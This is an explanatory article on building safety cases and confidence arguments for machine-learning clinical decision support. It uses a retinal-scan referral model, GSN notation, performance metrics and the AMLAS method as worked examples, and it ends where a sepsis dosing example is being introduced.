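# Confidence arguments for machine learning in safety-critical clinical decision support

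## What a safety case is, and why learned models need a different one

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient when they face a diagnosis or treatment decision. Much of it works from written rules. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) observed in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that such systems had their greatest effect in checking prescriptions, prompting clinicians to follow guidelines and calculating simple risk scores. A growing number of systems also contain a machine learning (ML) component, which learns its behaviour from patient data instead of following rules written by a developer. The rest of the system consists of ordinary software and the people and procedures around it. Before a hospital relies on such a system, the developer has to persuade reviewers that it is safe enough. A safety case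 is one established way to do this.

For example, a patient with failing central vision attends a "virtual" clinic, where staff take an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina made with reflected near-infrared light. An expert reads the scan and the patient's history and decides how urgently the patient needs treatment. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a model for this decision, built at the company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One neural network turns the scan into a map of 15 classes of tissue, disease and image fault. A second network uses the map to estimate the probability of each of several diagnoses and to suggest one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

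A clinic would use the model's output at only one point in the pathway, when the clinician considers its suggestion and decides how urgent the case is. If the suggestion were wrong and the clinician followed it, a patient with abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina could lose their sight while waiting.

### Hazard, risk and assurance

A hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient, such as an "observation only" suggestion for someone in the eye clinic who needs urgent care. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so a count of errors is a poor measure of risk. Missing an urgent referral can lead to the loss of an eye, which is much worse than the wasted appointment and worry caused by a needless one. De Fauw and colleagues therefore gave each type of diagnostic error penalty points based on their clinicians' judgement of its impact. The model's average penalty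 was lower than that of any of the eight experts in the comparison.

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system has some property, such as safety or security. An assurance case justifies that confidence with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has the property in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the definition in the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which ties the claim to a specific application and operating environment. For decision support, the operating environment means the patients, equipment, staff and clinical pathway covered by the developer's claim.

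"Acceptably" is harder to define. Britain's safety-critical industries share a legal test that requires operators to reduce a risk unless the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) found no comparable common standard in healthcare, where organisations made different decisions about which risks to reduce and how far. A developer who claims that a clinical system is acceptably safe therefore has to state what level of risk is acceptable and justify that choice.

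### An argument in five elements

Developers can write a safety case as prose, but many draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) gives each kind of statement its own shape. A small fragment for the eye clinic, with an invented safety limit, might contain these five elements:

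| Element | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (a "goal" in GSN) | Rectangle | The referral software is acceptably safe for sorting new patients by urgency. |
| Context | Rounded box | Patients have suspected macular disease and a scan from one make of scanner; a clinician makes the final decision. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in the hazard analysis. |
| Sub-claim (also a "goal") | Rectangle | The model marks fewer than 2% of urgent cases as "observation only". |
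| Evidence (a "solution") | Circle | Test results from 997 patients, 252 of whom needed urgent referral. |

Solid-headed arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows link a claim or strategy to its context. The context applies to the whole argument beneath it, so results from a different make of scanner could not support this sub-claim without an argument that the difference does not matter. A complete case would also need a sub-claim for every other hazard.

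The evidence in the table comes from a real study, in which De Fauw and colleagues reported that their model made no error of this kind on the 997 test patients. Zero errors in 252 cases is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, so the result supports a limit of 2% if the clinic's future patients resemble those in the test. This support also depends on the reference standard, which is the diagnosis or outcome that testers treat as correct. In this study, it came from a later review of each patient's records, which included information that nobody had at the first visit. Developers can attach a separate confidence argument to a step like this one to show why reviewers should trust it.

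The strategy of arguing over each hazard works only if the hazard analysis missed nothing important. A safety case can record that condition as an assumption, which GSN defines as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated and represents with an oval marked "A". The oval shows a reviewer where to object, but it does not make the assumption any safer. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that the notation documents an argument but does not establish its truth.

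### From Windscale to hospital software

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to a licensing regime, set up by law in 1959 and revised in 1965, that required a safety case. Other industries followed after disasters of their own. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and two years later an accident at Seveso in Italy prompted a European directive. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes how Britain implemented the directive in 1984 by making manufacturers write their own assessments of what could go wrong and how they would control it.

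The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations of 1992 put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into force, according to an evaluation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 1995). The railways came under similar regulations in 1994, during privatisation and after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. High-rise housing was added most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

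These reforms shifted the job of reasoning about safety from the regulator to the operator. Under prescriptive regulation, the authority specifies the precautions and the company complies. Wilkinson's example is a 1965 rule that barred factories from using a power press after a tool change until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Under goal-based regulation, the authority sets the aim and lets the company choose the means. The Factories Act 1961, for example, required secure fencing around dangerous machinery without specifying how. Under a safety case regime, the operator must identify the hazards, choose the controls and justify both to a regulator who can challenge the reasoning. This arrangement suits technologies that change faster than rulebooks, which helps to explain its appeal for machine learning. But industries adopted it because it seemed sensible, without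 trials showing that it prevents accidents.

Healthcare was late to adopt safety cases. In 2004 the National Patient Safety Agency reviewed the National Health Service's large computing programme and found neither formal risk assessment nor a formal system for managing clinical safety. The NHS then drew on defence and industrial standards, and in 2009 it introduced its own safety standards for health IT. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* now describes these standards as inadequate for artificial intelligence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. It responded with guidance that included an assurance case for that one type of device.

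### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Assurance for conventional software depends on tracing its behaviour back to written requirements. Engineers derive these requirements from the hazards, turn them into a detailed specification, and write code that a reviewer can compare with that specification. For example, a prescribing rule might raise an alert when a doctor orders metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient whose estimated kidney filtration rate is below 30. A pharmacist can check that threshold against the guideline, a programmer can find the line of code that contains it, and a tester can try values of 29 and 30 to confirm that only 29 triggers the alert.

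Nobody can write an equivalent rule for a retinal scan. Specialists recognise the disease but cannot define it in terms of the brightness of millions of points. Supervised learning, the usual method for such tasks, uses examples instead. The developer assembles pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input such as a scan and each y is the correct answer for it, and assumes that an unknown function f connects the two. Training adjusts the parameters of another function, h, to reduce a "loss", a measure of how far h's answers are from the correct ones. The developer hopes that h will also approximate f on patients outside the training set.

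Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that representative data sets replace a detailed specification in this process. For the retinal model, these data sets were 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients for the network that suggests referrals, and 877 partly hand-labelled scans for the network that maps the tissue.

Training data are an awkward specification for a model's behaviour. If the training set contains few patients of some kind, it doesn't define the right behaviour for them. Labels can also be unreliable. Challen and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, which experts diagnose inconsistently. The choice of loss function matters too, because some errors do more harm than others. Dermatologists tend to over-diagnose malignancy in doubtful moles because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.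 A model whose loss function counts all errors equally will not learn this caution unless its developers account for the difference in harm.

Reading the code does not fill the gap, because the code describes the network's layers and training procedure, while the behaviour depends on the many numerical parameters that training produced. De Fauw and colleagues trained several instances of their tissue-mapping network and found that they agreed where the image was clear but could differ where it was ambiguous. The whole system also worked well on scans from one make of machine but not on scans from another, even though no line of code was faulty. The team had to retrain the mapping network for the second scanner.

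A learned model is also harder to correct, for the same reason. When a regulator withdraws a drug, a programmer can change a prescribing rule by hand, but a model trained on past prescriptions has no data from after the withdrawal to learn the new practice from.

Paterson and colleagues conclude that established assurance methods are not applicable to ML components. That is convincing for the model itself, but most of the system around it is conventional. The software that retrieves the right patient's scan and displays the suggestion still has a specification, so the older methods still work on it. The upper part of the safety case also keeps its familiar form, since hazards to patients do not depend on how a developer built the software. The lower part has to change to include arguments about where the data came from, how the model was trained and how the finished model performed. Paterson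 and colleagues' method, AMLAS, organises these arguments into six stages, from defining the scope of the safety claim to deploying the component.

### How to measure a model's performance

Reviewers can learn so little from the code that they depend heavily on tests with patients whose diagnosis is already known. Most models produce a probability of disease, and the developer or hospital chooses a decision threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who trigger the alarm. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who don't trigger it. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, which is what a clinician looking at an alarm most wants to know.

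These figures can look very different for the same model. Suppose that 1,000 patients attend a clinic, that 5% of them have the disease, and that the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model catches 45 of the 50 patients with the disease and misses five. It also raises 95 false alarms, because 10% of a large healthy group outnumbers 90% of a small sick one. The positive predictive value is 45/140, or 32%, so about two alarms in three are false. Writing p for the proportion of patients who have the disease, the general formula is:

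positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be 90% if half the patients had the disease, but about 8% if only 1% did. If a developer tests a model in a specialist hospital and then sells it for screening the general population, where the disease is rarer, each alarm is less likely to be correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not.

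Two further measures use the predicted probabilities directly, without a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease. The review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that studies of ML prediction models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

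The omission matters because a model can have a high AUC and still give useless probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the women would stay in the same order. But the model would then report an 80% risk as 0.8%, and a surgeon who followed it would choose too limited an operation.

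Even a model with good AUC and good calibration may not be worth using, because neither measure accounts for the harm that errors cause. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the decision threshold should reflect that harm. For ADNEX, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, and a threshold of 40% means accepting at most one and a half. The model in the 1,000-patient example raises about two false alarms for each true one. If each alarm led to surgery, a clinician with the 10% threshold would rather act on the alarms than operate on nobody, but a clinician with the 40% threshold would not.

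## How a confidence argument supports a safety claim

In the eye-clinic example, the test results support the 2% limit only if the clinic's future patients resemble the test patients and the reference standard is right. The developer has to argue for both conditions, but they are reasons to believe the evidence rather than dangers to patients or ways of controlling them. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes putting such reasons in a separate confidence argument. The safety argument would cover the hazards and how the developer controls them, and the confidence argument would explain why a reviewer should believe the safety argument.

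### Why separate risk from confidence

Developers at the time usually combined the safety argument and the confidence argument in one. Hawkins and colleagues thought this made safety cases long and hard to follow, because almost any document might bear on safety and authors included many "just in case". A reviewer could easily overlook a missing step in all that material. Charles Haddon-Cave had already identified many of the same faults in his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

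Under their proposal, every claim in the safety argument must be about the system or one of its parts and must play a direct role in controlling a hazard. "The model marks fewer than 2% of urgent cases as 'observation only'" is such a claim. "A senior doctor checked the test labels" belongs in the confidence argument, because checking the labels gives a reviewer more reason to believe the error rate but does not itself make patients safer.

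An assurance claim point (ACP) connects the two. In GSN it is a small black rectangle on a link in the safety argument, with a name that leads to the matching confidence argument. The author of a safety case asserts something at every link, and what they assert depends on what the link joins:

| Link | What the author asserts | Eye-clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| From a claim to its sub-claims | The sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim. | Software that controls every listed hazard is acceptably safe. |
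| From a claim or strategy to its context | The context is appropriate and trustworthy. | The hazard list is complete and fits this clinic. |
| From a claim to its evidence | The evidence is appropriate and trustworthy. | Results from 997 patients can support the 2% limit. |

"Trustworthy" here means free from flaws. Test results are untrustworthy if the testers ran an old version of the model by mistake, or if someone corrupted the file before the analysis. "Appropriate" means suited to this particular claim. Flawless results from a different make of scanner would be trustworthy but inappropriate. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a separate sub-argument for each property, partly because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue and an author might otherwise argue only for that.

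### Assurance deficits

Every real safety case has assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence in an assertion. The confidence argument at a claim point therefore has to convince a sceptic that the assertion has good grounds, that the developer has looked for the deficits, and that those remaining are too small to cause concern. To show that a deficit is small, the developer can argue that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety case would still hold even if it existed.

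Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument refers to a design document that a fault in the word processor might have corrupted. The developer replies that nobody has reported such a fault, and that tests of the finished pump would expose any difference between the pump and its description.

A deficit is a gap in knowledge, and evidence that filled it could support or undermine the safety claim. For example, if nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, the program may or may not contain one. Developers can therefore use a list of deficits to narrow their search for evidence against the claim, which would otherwise be endless.

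The developer can respond to a deficit by changing the design, restricting how people use the system, adding an independent line of evidence to the safety argument, or strengthening the confidence argument. For example, the eye clinic could change the design by sending every scan with an ambiguous tissue map to a specialist, or restrict use by accepting scans from only one make of machine.

### The argument implicit in the retinal-scan study

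Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) applied these ideas to the DeepMind and Moorfields model in *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning*. The model's developers had not written a safety case, but their paper implied an argument for using the model, which Picardi and colleagues reconstructed. That argument based a claim about performance directly on test results.

Ophthalmologists prepared the 877 training scans for the first network, which maps the tissue, by outlining the tissue on only about three of the 128 slices in each scan. This took as much work as labelling about 21 scans completely. The second network, which suggests the referral, receives the first network's maps instead of the scan itself. De Fauw and colleagues trained it on maps of 14,884 scans. They trained five copies of each network from different random starting points and averaged the 25 resulting predictions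 for each scan.

The combined system suggested the wrong referral for 55 of the 997 test patients, an error rate of 5.5%. Its AUC for separating urgent referrals from all others was 0.9921. When the experts saw only the scans, the two best retina specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six experts did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight came close to the system's performance.

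On scans from the second make of machine, the original system suggested the wrong referral for 46.6% of 116 patients. After the team retrained the first network with 152 extra scans, the system was wrong for four of the 116 patients (3.4%), and its AUC for urgent referrals was 0.9993.

These AUCs measure the performance of the two networks working together. *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) gives a more detailed version of the argument, with a branch for each network, and uses both figures as evidence that the first network's maps do not depend on the scanner. The figures support that claim only indirectly, because the second network could still suggest the right referral from a flawed map. Comparing the maps with hand-labelled scans from both machines would test the claim more directly. Someone writing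 a confidence argument for the link between the figures and the claim would have had a good chance of noticing this problem.

### Six gaps and five claim points

Picardi and colleagues found that the implicit argument did not justify the clinical setting, the benchmark, the choice of model, the training data, the test data or the development process. To address these six gaps, they proposed a GSN pattern with five claim points. A GSN pattern is a template whose blanks a developer fills in for a particular system.

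ACP1 covers the operating environment. The study drew on 32 Moorfields sites in and around London, and Picardi and Habli limited their claims to that setting because they had no evidence that the results would hold elsewhere. A later trial, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), shows why the limit was needed. It tested the model, by then named Octane, on scans from high-street optometry practices. The model could process the scans of only 204 of the 396 participants. Even among images from the two makes of scanner it supported, 30% had an unsuitable size or format. A developer writing the confidence argument for ACP1 would need to list the scanners and file formats at the practices, and would have found this problem before the trial.

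ACP2 covers the benchmark, the standard the model has to meet. De Fauw and colleagues compared their model with four retina specialists and four optometrists, who had between 2.5 and 21 years of experience. All eight agreed on only 63.5% of cases, even with all the available information. "As good as an expert" is therefore a vague standard unless the developer specifies which experts and what information they had.

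The same point about the reference standard applies to the optometry trial. Measured against clinicians' judgement of whether a patient needed any referral, the model had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 20%. It referred 28 of the 35 patients who, by that judgement, did not need a referral. When Sharma and colleagues then rescored the model against its own preset referral rules, every patient it had referred counted as needing the referral.

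The two scores differ partly because the clinicians considered each patient's history and preferences, while the model had only the scan. Both measurements are valid, but they support different claims. Agreement with the preset rules shows that the model does what its designers intended. A hospital worried about unnecessary appointments needs the comparison with clinicians. The researchers chose the rule-based comparison only after the trial. A companion paper, *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), gives the model's sensitivity for urgent referrals as 74%, or about 20 of 27 patients. With so few urgent cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 89%.

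ACP3 covers the choice of model. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral, and its error rate was 5.5%, the same as the two-network design's. Since the two-network design is no more accurate, the better justification for it is that a clinician can inspect the tissue map and that a new scanner requires retraining only the first network. Picardi and Habli point out that the map does not show how the second network chooses a referral. They also marked as unfinished the claim that clinicians can readily interpret the map, because it was unclear how far clinicians would accept it.

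ACP4 covers the development data. The labels on the 14,884 training scans came from an automated search of patients' notes, combined with a review of the scans by ophthalmologists and optometrists. The eight experts in the comparison did not produce these labels, so their skill is not evidence of the quality of the training data. The mix of cases also needs an explanation, because only 9% of the training scans belonged to the "observation only" group, compared with 25% of the test scans.

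The development process has no claim point of its own, unlike the test data (ACP5), but it affects several claim points. If a team adjusted its model after seeing the test results, the test data would no longer be independent, and if it tried a hundred designs and reported only the best, the reasons for choosing that design would be weaker. In a 2020 follow-up, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues recommend a development log that records each change to the training and the reason for it. A reviewer could use such a log to check for both problems.

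### A confidence argument for the test data

Suppose that Moorfields wanted to use the 997-patient test to support the invented 2% limit. The argument at ACP5 could follow the structure that Hawkins and colleagues recommend and draw its evidence from De Fauw and colleagues:

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test data are a sound basis for the 2% limit at Moorfields. | Claims 2, 3 and 4 |
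| 2 | The data are trustworthy. | Claims 2.1 and 2.2 |
| 2.1 | The labels are correct. | Junior and senior graders reviewed each patient's full notes, including later visits. None of them was among the eight experts. |
| 2.2 | The developers did not use these patients to build the model. | The 997 patients were not in the training set, and the team chose the model's settings with a separate set of 993 scans. |
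| 3 | The data are appropriate. | Claims 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 |
| 3.1 | The patients resemble those the clinic will see. | All of them came to Moorfields with disturbed vision, and the test used only the scan from their referral. |
| 3.2 | The scans come from the right make of machine. | All 997 scans came from Topcon machines, the make named in the context. |
| 3.3 | There are enough urgent cases. | With no errors in 252 urgent cases, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 1.2%. |
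| 4 | The developer has identified the deficits, and those remaining are acceptable. | A review of how the team selected and labelled the patients |

Claim 4 is the hardest to support. The team excluded three patients from the test because their scans had too little signal to read. That is a minor deficit, because clinic staff would normally repeat such a scan. The team also excluded every condition with fewer than ten cases, so the test provides no evidence about rare diseases, some of which might need urgent treatment. Moorfields could rely on clinicians to catch these cases, but it would then need evidence that they do so when the software suggests "observation only".

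The proportions of the four referral groups are another deficit. Each group made up about a quarter of the test set, and a real clinic may see a different mix. This does not affect the 2% limit, which concerns only the urgent cases, but it would matter a great deal for a claim about positive predictive value.

The labels are a more serious concern. Suppose Moorfields sent a patient home, and another hospital later treated them for abnormal blood vessels that were already there when Moorfields saw them. The notes at Moorfields might still support an "observation only" label. If the model had also suggested observation only, the test would count a dangerous error as correct.

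The safety argument is very sensitive to this deficit. If the 249 "observation only" patients included just two such cases, the model would have made two errors in 254 urgent cases. That result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%, which exceeds the limit. The developer would have to show that such cases are very unlikely, for example by tracing the "observation only" patients and checking what happened to their sight. Until then, claims 1 and 4 lack adequate support.

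### What separation gains, and where the questions end

All of this detail takes up one black rectangle in the safety argument. A clinician can review the hazards without reading about label checks, and a statistician can go straight to ACP5. Hawkins and colleagues reported that their early attempts to separate the two arguments produced clearer and shorter safety arguments. That is encouraging, but it is the proposers' own experience, not a comparison of reviewers working with and without the split.

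Separation also creates a lot of work. The top level of the insulin-pump example has five claim points, and part of the argument for one of its five hazards adds another five. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the developer of a large system may not be able to write a confidence argument for every assertion, and recommend prioritizing the assertions behind the most important reductions in risk. A developer who follows this advice should tell reviewers which claim points have no argument, because it is most tempting to leave out the awkward ones.

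Checking claim points one at a time can miss a weakness they share, so Hawkins and colleagues want an overall confidence argument to include a search for deficits common to several parts of the case. At Moorfields, for example, the labels in both the training data and the test data depended partly on the hospital's own records. If those records consistently missed one kind of patient, the model could learn the mistake and the test could count it as correct.

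A confidence argument also consists of claims and evidence, so a sceptic can question it too. Claim 2.1 depends on graders who read the notes, and a reviewer could ask for evidence that the graders were competent, then for evidence about whoever assessed them. Picardi and colleagues' 2020 pattern shows this regress by including two further claim points, ACP7 and ACP8, inside the confidence argument.

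Hawkins and colleagues give two practical rules for when to stop. The developer breaks a claim down until "no reasonable observer would deny" that the cited item is evidence for it, and matches the effort spent on each deficit to the risk it creates. Under these rules, the developer should address the graders' competence, because two wrong labels could overturn the result, but should spend little effort on the choice of word processor for the report.

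Both rules depend on judgement, and the first to judge is the developer, who wants the case to succeed. Independent evidence would help, but more argument from the same people would not solve the problem. Picardi and colleagues recommend a separate assurance team that collects its own test data, looks for difficult and rare cases, and withholds the data from the developers until the model is final. Some researchers also try to quantify the remaining doubt, which Hawkins and colleagues left to others.

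### What the pattern leaves to the wider safety case

Five complete confidence arguments would support only a claim about the model's performance. Picardi and Habli acknowledge that their case does not directly address patient safety, and they leave open whether matching human experts is good enough. A clinic could install a model that outperforms every specialist and still harm patients if the software attached the model's suggestions to the wrong records, or if an urgent referral waited unread in a queue.

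The 2020 version of the pattern is closer to a safety case. Picardi and colleagues replaced the claim about a benchmark with a claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements, which the developer derives from the hazards of the whole system. For the eye clinic, a claim such as the 2% limit would replace "performs as well as the two best specialists". The new pattern also has a sixth claim point, ACP6, for the evidence that the model meets its requirements. The claim about the model is then part of a larger argument, with separate claims about connecting the model to the rest of the system, monitoring it in use and managing updates.

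The 2020 paper also describes how to fill in a confidence argument. The developer lists the properties that the data or model should have, the work done to achieve each one, and the evidence that the work succeeded. In one example, a component is required to recognise conditions in scans from UK hospitals. If those hospitals use four models of MRI machine, the developer has to gather data from all four and show that the training set includes it. For high-street optometry, the developer would have had to check the scanners at each practice. Picardi and colleagues called deriving the requirements an open challenge.

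The York researchers then developed their six-stage method, AMLAS, and published its first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) examined whether the method suits healthcare. Their team included staff from NHS Digital and two health technology companies, and one of the York researchers. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* now gives developers healthcare considerations to review as they work through AMLAS and its argument patterns.

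## Turning clinical hazards into requirements for a model

The 2% limit in the eye-clinic example is invented. A real limit has to be based on the harm that the error could do to a patient. Testing the model cannot supply it, because testing measures how often the model makes the error, not how often it may safely do so.

### From harm to a number

From the hazard of a wrong "observation only" suggestion, which could cost a patient their sight, the developer and the clinic derive a system safety requirement. This is a condition on the whole pathway of software, staff and procedures. (Makers of medical devices already analyse hazards under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of their products.)

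Suppose the limit for the whole pathway is five urgent patients wrongly assigned to observation in every 1,000. A clinician reviews each of the model's suggestions. If clinicians catch three out of four errors, the model can make up to 20 errors per 1,000 urgent patients, or 2%, because only five will remain uncorrected. This calculation ignores mistakes that clinicians make when the model is right.

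The model's error limit therefore depends partly on how many of its errors clinicians catch. If they caught only half, the limit would fall to 1%. The test on 997 patients would then no longer be good enough, because its result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%.

Developers often infer a model's safety from its performance. Laher and colleagues held workshops with two companies, one whose model reads mammograms and one whose model predicts which patients will need unplanned hospital care. Both judged safety mostly by performance figures that they had not explicitly derived from the hazards of the wider system. The second company, for example, required an AUC above 0.80, but an AUC does not show how many high-risk patients the service will miss at its chosen threshold. The mammography company found it "difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety",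 although it accepted that the safety of the whole system depends on more than the model's figures. Two companies are a small sample, but both were deploying their models or ready to do so.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS gives developers a route from the system safety requirements to a finished safety case for the ML component. The version that Paterson and colleagues published in 2025 has these stages:

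| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the component has to meet, and in what setting |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into conditions that engineers can measure on a model |
| 3. Data management | Specifies, gathers and checks data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models, logs each design decision and selects one model |
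| 5. Model verification | Tests that model on data the development team has not seen and, where possible, proves some of its properties mathematically |
| 6. Model deployment | Checks that the model still meets its requirements inside the real system, and plans how to monitor it |

At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a GSN pattern with the evidence from that stage, and the six completed patterns form the safety case. They do this while developing the model, and often have to return to earlier stages. For instance, if verification shows that the model fails on blurred scans, they may have to rewrite a requirement and collect more blurred scans.

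The hazard analysis comes before AMLAS and is not part of it, so the scoping pattern assumes that the analysis identified the right system safety requirements.

### Scoping and requirements in detail

In the scoping stage, the developer describes the operating environment, the system and the component's job, then allocates some of the system safety requirements to the component. These requirements do not yet refer to machine learning or its metrics, and they would apply equally to a conventional program doing the same job.

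Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which a developer might set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then use the number of signs on a typical route to work out the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames as the car approaches a sign, so the software has several chances to detect it, but must do so early enough for the car to brake comfortably.

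They derive three illustrative requirements from these considerations. The component must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

The requirements stage turns these conditions into measurements of the model. Developers using AMLAS must set at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness, meaning that the model keeps performing well when its inputs vary. For the stop signs, the performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The robustness requirement is that the score stays at or above 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when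 signs are damaged or partly hidden. For a retinal model, the conditions might instead include scanner settings and poor image quality.

The developer then has to validate the translation, either by asking experts to review it or by simulating a system that meets the new requirements. In the stop-sign example, a model could miss too many signs and still reach a combined score of 0.90 if it located the others very accurately, so the developer must show that a model with this score would also meet all three original limits. In a clinical system, where some errors do much more harm than others, a separate limit for each kind of error would be easier to defend.

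The completed argument for this stage contains the claims that the model meets its requirements and that those requirements faithfully express the ones allocated to the component. Test results can support only the first claim. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise metrics for safety requirements is still an open problem.

### What the NHS guidance adds

AMLAS is meant for any industry, while NHS Digital's supplementary guidance, last edited in 2023, deals with difficulties common in healthcare, beginning with who takes part in the hazard analysis. It warns that engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly on their own, and recommends including clinicians who work in the pathway. The group can follow an established technique such as the structured what-if technique, in which participants go through the system asking "what if" questions.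 A nurse at the eye clinic might ask what happens if an urgent suggestion arrives on a Friday evening, after the last doctor has gone home.

The guidance also warns that a model can perform well without being safe, particularly where developers have few examples of a rare condition. The 2% limit does not solve this problem, because if a rare condition accounted for 1% of urgent cases, a model could miss every patient who had it and still meet the limit. The developer would need a separate requirement for that condition, or a procedure that keeps such patients away from the model.

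Some requirements are hard to measure. The guidance calls properties such as trust "soft constraints" and recommends adding them to the requirements argument with defined criteria, which may be largely qualitative. It particularly emphasizes interpretability for clinicians, and notes that people define such terms differently. Under the guidance, requirements should also address human factors such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong.

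The guidance does not provide the criteria, so developers have to write their own. They can make some soft constraints measurable by working out how the safety argument depends on them. The 2% limit is based on the assumption that clinicians catch three out of four wrong suggestions. "Clinicians can interpret the output" could therefore become "clinicians who see a wrong 'observation only' suggestion overrule it at least 75% of the time", which developers can test.

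### A system that recommends doses for sepsis

Deriving requirements is harder when nobody knows the right answer. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by severe infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but experts do not agree on how much of each a particular patient needs. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a system to recommend these doses.

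Since there are no correct doses to use as labels, the AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, a method for learning a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The developers divided each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour periods and assigned each period to one of 750 "states", or groups of similar measurements. In each state the system can choose among 25 "actions", each combining one of five fluid dose levels with one of five vasopressor dose levels. The reward is +100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. A "policy" is a rule that gives an action for every state, and its "value" is the average total reward per patient if the policy were followed. Training searches for the policy with the highest value.

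Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, which would be unethical with real patients. The AI Clinician learned instead from hospital records of the treatments doctors had given and what happened next.

### Four rules for dangerous doses

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning. The team included several of the AI Clinician's developers and two York researchers. The work was partly an experiment with the method, because AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning and Paterson and colleagues still list extending it to reinforcement learning as future work.

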